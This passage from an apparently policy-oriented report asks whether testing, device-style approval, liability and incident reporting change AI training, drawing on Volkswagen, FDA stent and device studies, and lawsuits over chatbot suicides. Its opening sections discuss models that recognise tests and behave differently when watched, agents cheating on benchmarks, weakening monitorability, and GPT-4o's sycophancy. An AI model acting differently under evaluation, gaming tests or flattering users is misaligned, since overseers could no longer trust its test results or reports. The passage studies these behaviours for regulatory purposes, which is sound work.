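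Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A regulator therefore can't correct for test recognition just by demanding a higher score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

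### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive regulators. Investigators could examine the software and the company's records, and American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison. But an AI model can learn during training to behave differently when it is being tested, even if everyone at the company wanted to prevent this, and there may be no line of code or incriminating email for investigators to find.

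*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can behave differently outside its tests. The model may have learned habits that depend on features its tests happen to share, and so may not behave well in unfamiliar situations. Or it may use signs of a test to pursue a different objective there than elsewhere. According to the paper, the two can't be told apart from behaviour within the tests. Yet they call for different responses, because more varied training might fix a fragile habit but might only teach a strategic model to recognise more kinds of test.

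A law that punished only deliberate deception would miss both. American emission rules are a better precedent, because they define a "defeat device" largely by whether it makes pollution controls less effective in normal driving. An AI rule could likewise require a model to behave consistently in tests and in use, whatever the developer intended. Anthropic already asks this of Claude in its constitution.

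Enforcing such a rule would be harder than enforcing an emission limit. West Virginia's researchers could measure the same gas on the road as in the laboratory and compare both results with one legal limit. Nobody has an equally direct measure of honesty, and a model's tasks in use differ from those in any test. Its results may therefore differ because the tasks differ rather than because the model recognized the test.

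### Remedies from car regulation

After Volkswagen's admission, the EPA told car makers that it might test their vehicles under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. In 2017, the EU began requiring road tests for new types of car, in addition to laboratory tests. In both cases, makers could no longer prepare for just one known procedure.

AI testers can vary their tests more cheaply than crash laboratories can. Gray Swan, a security company, tests whether agents cheat with 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Varying the tests makes it harder to raise a model's score by training it on particular questions, but it may not help if the model recognises tests in general.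 On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a separate programming task with known flaws.

Checks in ordinary use avoid part of this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary, but that control should depend mainly on staged releases, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A provider that hosts its model can observe far more of its use than a car maker can observe of ordinary driving. But monitoring works only if misconduct leaves detectable signs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some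 faster than they had expected.

Recalls deal with faults that tests before sale are unlikely to find. Takata's airbags, for example, became dangerous after years of heat and humidity degraded the chemical that inflated them. Some exploded and sprayed metal at drivers and passengers. American regulators had about 67 million of the airbags recalled, and repairs took years because each owner had to bring in the car. An AI provider can replace a hosted model for every user in a day, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

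A recall order also doesn't determine what the repair will be. If regulators want a developer to correct the weights, they have to test the replacement with its filters off and in situations the developer didn't choose. Volkswagen's 2014 recall seemed to fix its cars, but California tested them again and found that it hadn't.

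## Does approval before sale improve a product or freeze it? Evidence from medical devices

Medical device makers often face a second check like California's. After a regulator has reviewed a product, the maker may need another review before making an important change. Review before sale gives the maker a reason to collect evidence that the product works, but it also makes later improvements slower and more expensive. If the product contains a trained model, an approval rule can lead the maker to leave the weights unchanged.

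### Two routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. High-risk (Class III) devices, such as coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a heart artery, generally need full approval, for which the maker must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Makers of moderate-risk (Class II) devices can usually get clearance instead by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Low-risk (Class I) devices generally need only registration. A separate route, De Novo, covers new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

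*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies. Their FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for full approval and $24 million for clearance. Clearance also delayed sales by an average of ten months.

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that clearance was not enough to assure safety. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) argues that makers often avoid the latest technology because using it would weaken their claim that a new device resembles an older one. If so, clearance can hold back a device's design before the device exists.

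In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies review all but the lowest-risk devices. During the years economists have studied most closely, these bodies certified that a high-risk device was safe and performed as intended, while the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, often from a large randomised trial.

### What longer trials revealed about stents

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to estimate the value of the extra evidence. They had monthly data from 2004 to 2013 on the stents that hospitals in Europe and the United States bought and used. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe.

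American doctors knew more than European doctors about the stents available to them. Makers had published a clinical trial for 85% of FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313 patients. For stents sold only in Europe, the figures were 20% and 280 patients.

To find out whether doctors valued this evidence, Grennan and Town studied European hospitals, which could already use stents that were still in American trials. When these stents first went on sale in Europe, they were about as unpredictable as stents that never entered an American trial. Over the following months, European doctors' use of the stents in trials grew and became steadier. Neither happened with the other stents, which suggests that doctors there were learning from the American trials.

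Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would maximize the combined benefit to patients and device makers. The optimal trials would last 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required and raise that benefit by 3.9% to 6.3%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Europe's potential gain fell to between 1.0% and 2.7% when they accounted for what European doctors learned from American trials.

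The extra testing helped doctors choose between stents, but the study provides no evidence that it led engineers to design better ones. Grennan and Town treat the set of inventions as fixed and leave the effect on early research to future work. They also can't estimate the value of safety review, because both regions required it. They warn against applying their numbers to other products, since the results depend heavily on how uncertain doctors are about a new device. When they halved that uncertainty in the model, the benefit of longer trials almost disappeared.

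### Lighter review and more lawsuits

Rogers studied the effect on design more directly. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower class, and Rogers compared what happened to these devices and to similar ones whose class did not change. The FDA moved twelve types, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Another 56, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I.

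| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | Clearance replaced full approval | Clearance no longer required |
| Patent applications | At least 140% higher | 62% higher, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Serious injuries | No consistent change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations 61% to 71% lower |
| Makers' legal protection | Largely unchanged | Lost |

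The results for the first group suggest that full approval had been holding products back. Submissions of new devices jumped as soon as the lighter rules applied, partly because companies could now sell designs that approval costs had stalled. Patent applications rose more gradually, which is consistent with companies starting new research. The least experienced companies increased their submissions most.

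The fall in injuries in the second group is more surprising, since these devices no longer needed any review. Rogers attributes it mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, the maker of a cleared device could often defend itself in court by pointing to its compliance with FDA rules. Makers of Class I devices had no such defence, so the move to Class I left them more exposed to damages.

Two further results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy. And safety did not improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers had already lost the legal defence. So removing review probably did not itself make the earlier devices safer.

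Rogers cautions that the FDA picked devices with relatively low risks for their class, so the results may not hold for other devices. The main injury figures also don't adjust for how often doctors used each device, although the pattern was similar for the 15 types where Rogers could adjust for this. Engineers need time to learn how a new kind of device fails, and the estimates imply that moving a device from Class III to Class II tends to worsen safety if the type is less than about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years.

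### A supplier that changed its customers

Legal exposure had a very different effect on companies that supplied implant materials. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) traces this effect to Vitek, a maker of artificial jaw joints that went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break apart. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

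Galasso and Luo reproduce a January 1993 letter in which DuPont told its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and several other suppliers also withdrew.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Implant patents by American companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily find other suppliers. A general loss of confidence in implants is therefore a less likely cause. Congress shielded material suppliers from most of these claims in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

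Patenting of the polymers themselves didn't noticeably change. Implants brought in a tiny part of the suppliers' revenue, so abandoning that market was easier than altering a material they sold to many industries. A provider of a general-purpose AI model could respond the same way, by forbidding medical uses without changing the model's weights. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because harms are hard to predict and many of the firms that build on a supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt.

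Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't weigh this against the injuries that fewer or safer implants might have prevented. Their later work on lawsuits against device makers is more favourable to liability. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2024) reports that companies introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories during the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, and that product introductions recovered soon afterwards. The companies' patenting did not slow, and Galasso and Luo found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that litigation seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices.

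### Why AI devices stopped learning

The FDA has authorised devices that use AI since 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, under a system that assumes the device will stay largely the same. If the maker wants to change the device, the FDA generally requires another submission.

This suited "locked" algorithms, whose weights don't change after clearance. A locked model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same scan, and the version in the hospital is the one the FDA reviewed. A model that kept learning from patient data could drift from that version, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out, and nobody would have checked whether it was still safe.

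But a locked model can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, doctors change how they work, and the mix of patients shifts. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, explain that an update to correct this may require a new assessment in Europe, and that the cost often leads makers to sell a model that stays fixed. This is the judgement of experts, some of whom work for the device maker Philips, and they didn't measure how many useful updates makers gave up.

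### Approving the retraining in advance

In 2019 the FDA proposed a way for makers to update a model without a new submission each time. Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the original device, and the FDA reviews the two together. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

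1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including how the maker will handle data and retrain the model.
3. An assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and of how the maker will limit the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company trained the model on images from three hospitals, where the software finds 90% of cases. At hospitals with different X-ray machines, it finds only 80%. The company's plan lets it retrain the model on images from new hospitals, as long as the software still looks only for collapsed lungs in adults.

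The plan also requires the company to set aside test images from both groups of hospitals and never train on them. A new version must find at least 88% of cases in each group without raising more false alarms than before. The first retrained version finds 92% at the new hospitals but only 85% at the original three, so it fails. The company adds more of the original images and trains again. This version finds 91% at the new hospitals and 89% at the original three, and the company can release it without asking the FDA.

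If the new hospitals see 1,000 collapsed lungs a year, the update cuts the number the software misses from 200 to 90. If the company had needed a new clearance that took ten months, the old version would have missed about 92 more cases in the meantime. But if the company had retrained the software without testing its performance at the original hospitals, it might have released the first retrained version and made care there worse.

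The size of the test also matters. With 200 cases of collapsed lung, a measured rate of 90% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 85% to 93%, so the company couldn't reliably detect a fall of two points. If it later wanted the software to find broken ribs, it would have to go back to the FDA. The guidance lists when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

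One company has published the results of an update under such a plan. Its product, Fibresolve, analyses lung scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, which combines the original model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the company to show that the new version wasn't ten or more percentage points worse than the old one.

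Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients. The new one identified 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled it out in about three more of the 217 others. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so the plan let the maker change the model and guarded against a large decline, but didn't require an improvement. The maker's staff took part in the study. They trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one, so the results don't show how well the process works with data from new hospitals.

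### How common these plans are

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). When the list had 1,247 entries, 96% had been cleared for their similarity to existing devices, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Few AI devices have gone through full approval, so the benefits of long trials for stents can't be assumed to apply to them.

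Most makers also don't have advance permission to retrain their models. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found that 28 of them, or 16.7%, had change control plans, which can give this permission. The FDA Law Blog counts 253 AI devices authorised that year, so the share among all 253 may differ.

The public summaries of the 168 devices often left out basic facts about the patients in the data. Only 43.5% gave the patients' sex, and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. A maker may have tested its model on these groups without publishing the results, but a hospital can't tell from the summary whether the model was tested on patients like its own. The hospital would need to know that to judge whether the model needs retraining.

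### Models without a single intended use

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, so there is no record yet of how approval affects the retraining of such models. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes one idea from the agency's 2026 paper, a competence assessment that starts with benchmark tests and then confirms the results in clinical use.

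Change control plans depend on a product having a narrow purpose. The X-ray company can test how well its software detects collapsed lungs because the software does nothing else. A general-purpose model writes code, gives advice and answers questions that nobody anticipated, and training that improves one of these abilities can damage another. Developers often don't know what a training run will teach a model, so they would struggle to describe the changes in advance. Freyer and colleagues think that even in medicine, such plans can't accommodate systems that keep learning without a fixed limit or agents that consult changing databases.

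A regulator could still use a plan for one part of a model's behaviour. Under the ban on drug doses described earlier, a provider could promise that every new version would refuse to give personal doses at least as reliably as the last, without refusing more questions about what a drug treats. The provider could then retrain as often as it liked, if it tested both behaviours each time. Frequent updates would be much harder if every version needed a full review. The ten-month average delay for cleared devices is longer than the few months in which, by Dean Ball's account, AI developers recover much of the cost of training.

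The stent study also suggests when a long review would be worth the wait. In Grennan and Town's model, testing is most valuable when people are very unsure how good a product is, as they are with new AI models. But the tests also have to be informative. When Grennan and Town cut the precision of trials to a fifth, the best policy added at most one month of testing. Current tests of AI behaviour may be closer to those less precise trials than to real clinical trials, although nobody has estimated their value in the same way.

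Learning after release could replace some of the testing before sale. Grennan and Town estimate that the benefit to patients and makers would have risen by 15% to 18% if doctors had learned as much from ordinary use of stents as from trials, at no extra cost. But doctors learned almost nothing this way, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what later happened to the patient. AI providers have a similar gap, because they seldom find out what people did with a model's answers.

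## Does the threat of damages change training?

Developers can learn from lawsuits about some of the harm their models do after release. An injured person who sues has to link the injury to the product, and the maker has to pay if the court agrees. Liability doesn't require a list of forbidden behaviour or approval before sale. Developers decide how careful to be based on what carelessness may cost them.

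### How much care a developer will pay for

In the standard economic account, a developer chooses a level of care, x. Care costs c(x), and an accident that does damage D happens with probability p(x), which falls as care rises. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it minimises c(x) + p(x)D. This sum is also what care and accidents cost society, so the developer's cheapest choice is also the best one for society.

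Suppose a chatbot might cause $100 million of harm, and its developer has three options. The last four columns show the developer's total expected cost, in millions of dollars, depending on the share of the harm it expects to pay for.

| Option | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Pays 100% | Pays 70% | Pays 50% | Pays 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10% | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Add a filter | 2 | 5% | 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
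| Add a filter and retrain | 5 | 1% | 6 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The developer retrains the model if it expects to pay for all of the harm, only adds a filter if it expects to pay for 70% or 50%, and does nothing if it expects to pay for 20%. Retraining costs $3 million more than the filter alone and prevents another $4 million of expected harm, so with these numbers, liability changes training only if the developer expects to pay for at least 75% of the harm. The threshold for adding the filter is 40%.

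Developers usually pay for less than the full harm they cause. Some victims never connect an injury with a product, some can't afford to sue, and others can't prove what caused the injury. In a 1998 article, *Punitive Damages*, the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the textbook correction, which is to divide the harm by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If one victim in five would win, courts should award five times the harm, and the developer in the example would then retrain.

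### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

Higher awards don't help if the company can't pay them. Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in a 1986 article. A developer with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, even if it causes $100 million in harm, so it faces the costs in the last column and does nothing. It also has little reason to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay.

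The largest AI companies could pay for most ordinary injuries, but not for a catastrophe. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, it could cover only 5%, and after a bad enough disaster there might be no working court to make it pay even that.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed a risk of a disaster too large to compensate. Suppose a flaw gives a model a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million, and a 1% chance of causing a $5 million accident. Adding $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident would raise the developer's expected bill by 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, giving it a reason to fix the flaw before either event. Weil would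 also hold developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. That would limit the award here to about $45 million, and its expected value to $450,000 instead of $10 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's awards would punish harm that hasn't happened to anyone. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high.

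Others doubt that lawsuits can do so much. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare in 2024, treat tort law as a supplement to regulation of the most advanced models, not a replacement. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance would shield developers who meet certified standards from claims over their customers' misuse. Weil's method also depends on a smaller accident happening first, because courts can't warn developers in time if a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe.

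### Negligence and strict liability

A developer must pay damages for negligence only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict product liability, it must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful.

The difference can affect training. If the developer that expects to pay for 70% of the harm is liable for every accident, its cheapest option is the filter, at $5.5 million against $5.7 million for retraining. But if a court would find any developer that hadn't retrained negligent, retraining would remove the threat of damages and cost $5 million, so the developer would retrain. The court must know, however, that retraining was feasible and worth its cost, and outsiders rarely see enough of a developer's work to judge that.

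In practice, American courts blur the distinction. When someone claims that a product's design is defective, courts often weigh its risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer design was available. The injured person may therefore still need evidence of how the developer could have trained the model differently.

The first obstacle for such claims is that American courts have usually treated software as a service, not as a product, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, the company argued that its app was not a product. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge let the product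 claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Training is hard to classify under this distinction because it is a design choice that takes effect through what the chatbot says.

### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. People can claim for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm without proving fault. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

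Several provisions help people who can't see inside a model. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. But the company can choose the kind of update, and a new filter may be enough.

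The directive has gaps. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a provider might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. In most countries a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

Injured people can also claim from the maker of a defective component, and that maker may be the provider of a general-purpose model built into another firm's product. In Tsoy's game, moving liability from downstream firms to the provider didn't change the provider's training, because the fees adjusted. This result assumes that the downstream firms would have paid the damages. If a small firm would have gone bankrupt instead, a claim against the provider raises the share of the harm that companies in the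 supply chain expect to pay for.

### From a withdrawn update to suits by ten states

The suits over ChatGPT and self-harm are the closest thing to a test of whether liability changes training. But before any of them was filed, complaints from users were enough to make OpenAI undo a change in training. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that the training had used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check.

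On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents claimed that ChatGPT had advised Adam on suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They blamed GPT-4o's human-like manner and its tendency to agree, which they described as deliberate design choices. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content without ending the conversation. If so, the software detected the danger but did not respond to it adequately.

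OpenAI announced parental controls in September and reported on October 27 that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model. Ten days later, seven more plaintiffs sued. Ortutay (2025) reports in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* that four of these cases concerned suicides and that all seven plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings.

State governments followed in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that these suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. On October 23, Texas became at least the tenth state to sue. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose company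 competes with OpenAI, was funding the Texas attorney general's Senate campaign.

Some of these claims give a company more reason to change training than others. A company can respond to a claim of deceptive advertising by changing the advertising, and to a claim of failure to warn by adding a warning. A claim of defective design concerns the product itself. In the petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the private plaintiffs' lawyers list ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its constant availability, its human-like mannerisms and its habit of affirming users' emotions. Engineers could alter the first two without changing the model's weights, but the other two come largely from training.

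### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes in unusual detail how staff defined the kinds of harm, measured them, had outside experts review the definitions, changed the model and product, and measured again. Staff wrote guides to good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating different models' answers.

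The changes were of three main kinds:

- **Post-training.** OpenAI taught GPT-5, the default model, to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people towards professional help. It also taught the model to avoid affirming delusions and to encourage contact with other people.
- **Rerouting.** Software now passed sensitive conversations that had begun with other models to safer ones. This left the weights of the other models as they were.
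- **Testing.** The company had long tested new models on suicide and self-harm. It added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases.

OpenAI also gave users more access to crisis hotlines and reminded them to take breaks. Overall, it estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses in recent use | Automated test score, August GPT-5 | Automated test score, new GPT-5 | Clinicians' estimate of the fall since GPT-4o |
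|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores are the best evidence here of a change in the weights, because they come from testing two versions of one model on the same difficult conversations. On self-harm, the share of failures fell from 23% to 9%. The 65% fall for self-harm in ordinary use is harder to interpret, because OpenAI attributes it to both the improved model and additional safeguards, and some of it may come from rerouting.

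The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o includes any improvements OpenAI had already made when it first released GPT-5 in August, before the Raine suit. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

OpenAI wrote the standard, built the tests and published the results, so it could have chosen measures that made it look good. It acknowledges that the tests contain deliberately hard cases and that later figures may not be comparable. Even a partial improvement is important because the problem affects so many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about a million people a week based on the 700 million weekly users it claimed that August.

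### Did the lawsuits cause the retraining?

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI promised an update to better handle long conversations and users in crisis. The new version of GPT-5 dates from October 3, less than six weeks later, and the company reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The suit could have made this work more urgent, since that is enough time for a round of post-training.

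But OpenAI had started before the suit. On August 4, three weeks earlier, it said it was working with more than 90 doctors on how ChatGPT should respond in complex conversations. It released GPT-5 a few days later, and on the day of the suit it said GPT-5 was already less sycophantic and less likely to encourage emotional reliance than GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues tested both models, and their results support the claim of an early improvement.

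Lawsuits were not the only pressure. Newspapers had carried stories about chatbots and delusions all summer. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies, including OpenAI, and bereaved parents testified before Congress. In October California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. In December Anthropic, which none of these suits named, described similar work on how Claude responds to people at risk. OpenAI had already reported its retraining before the seven suits were filed in November, so they can't have caused it unless OpenAI expected them.

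Such expectations make the effect of liability hard to isolate. Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the Florida ruling of May 2025 showed every chatbot company that a design claim could survive. OpenAI's work in early August may have been partly a response to that threat. The company's own account doesn't settle this, since it mentions no lawsuit, and California law may give the company a reason not to mention one. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that plaintiffs in strict liability cases may use a later improvement as evidence that the earlier product was defective. If OpenAI said it had retrained the model because of the Raine case, that statement could therefore help the Raines.

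The family's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI had earlier moved in the opposite direction, loosening its rules on self-harm in the months before Adam died. *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* (Jungco, 2025) reports this allegation, relying on The Guardian's account. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests that promoted or encouraged self-harm. The family says later versions had the chatbot stay in the conversation and offer comfort.

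If the allegation is true, the general threat of liability didn't stop OpenAI from weakening a protection, and some of the October improvement may have fixed a problem OpenAI had created. But the retraining didn't simply restore the old rule. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the new model comforts a frightened user, suggests a crisis line and then invites the user to keep talking. The Raines' lawyers fault ChatGPT for never ending the conversation, whereas OpenAI trained it to continue more safely. A damages claim can make a developer change its model while leaving the developer unsure which of these behaviours a court would accept.

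The Raine suit most likely sped up and enlarged work that OpenAI had already begun in response to publicity and its own research. Internal messages and training schedules could show how much the suit added, and the plaintiffs may obtain them as the cases proceed.

### Character.AI closed the product to teenagers

Character.AI also tried changing its model first. In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, it announced new filters and a separate version for teenagers with stricter limits, especially on romantic content. In late November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, as NewsNation's *Google, chatbot start-up to settle teen suicide, self-harm lawsuits* (2026) reports. It planned to offer them a different product.

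A ban on minors doesn't protect vulnerable adults, and it works only if the company can tell who is a minor. It also resembles DuPont's decision to stop supplying implant makers instead of changing its materials. The two chatbot companies probably chose differently because of what they sell. Emotional attachment is a large part of Character.AI's appeal, so training the model to discourage it would damage the product. People use ChatGPT mostly for other things, so OpenAI could make it less of a companion without losing most of its business. OpenAI also separated users by age, with parental controls and work on predicting a user's age. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) mentions another such measure, [ChatGPT for Teens], a set of features with stronger safeguards introduced in August 2026.

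### What the courts have decided

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the start-up's founders, agreed in principle to settle lawsuits brought by several families. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The settlements ended the case that had produced the Florida ruling, so no jury will decide whether that chatbot's design was defective.

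The cases against OpenAI have moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, a California judge grouped twelve of them, including the Raines', and paused them until another judge took charge. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, expected three new suits to join the group in October. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned the overlap with the state cases and didn't decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

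Causation will be hard to prove. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's November 2025 response to the Raines' lawsuit. The company said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. If juries accept such defences, developers will expect to pay for less of the harm, and the economic model predicts that they will retrain less.

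Courts can also order a company to act, but the clearest order so far concerns one user's access rather than training. In April 2026, a California judge required OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The states want broader remedies. Texas is asking for a ban on ChatGPT for minors, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

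Meta's settlement suggests that such suits can win product changes as well as money. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A similar settlement with OpenAI could set standards for how its models behave towards children, but the company could meet a requirement for age limits or parental controls without retraining its models.

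## Do incident reports lead to retraining?

An incident-reporting duty requires a developer to tell an authority about an incident within days, whereas a lawsuit may take years to establish what went wrong with a model. But several more steps have to follow the report before the model's weights change, and the law usually requires only the early ones.

### From a fault to new weights

Suppose that a user takes a drug dose recommended by a chatbot and ends up in hospital. To get from this event to a safer model, people have to do six things:

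1. **Detection:** someone connects the injury with the chatbot's answer.
2. **Reporting:** the provider sends the facts to an authority.
3. **Diagnosis:** engineers find out why the model gave the answer. The cause could be a gap in its training examples, a badly designed reward or a downstream firm's instructions.
4. **A new case:** staff turn the conversation into training examples, a permanent test or both.
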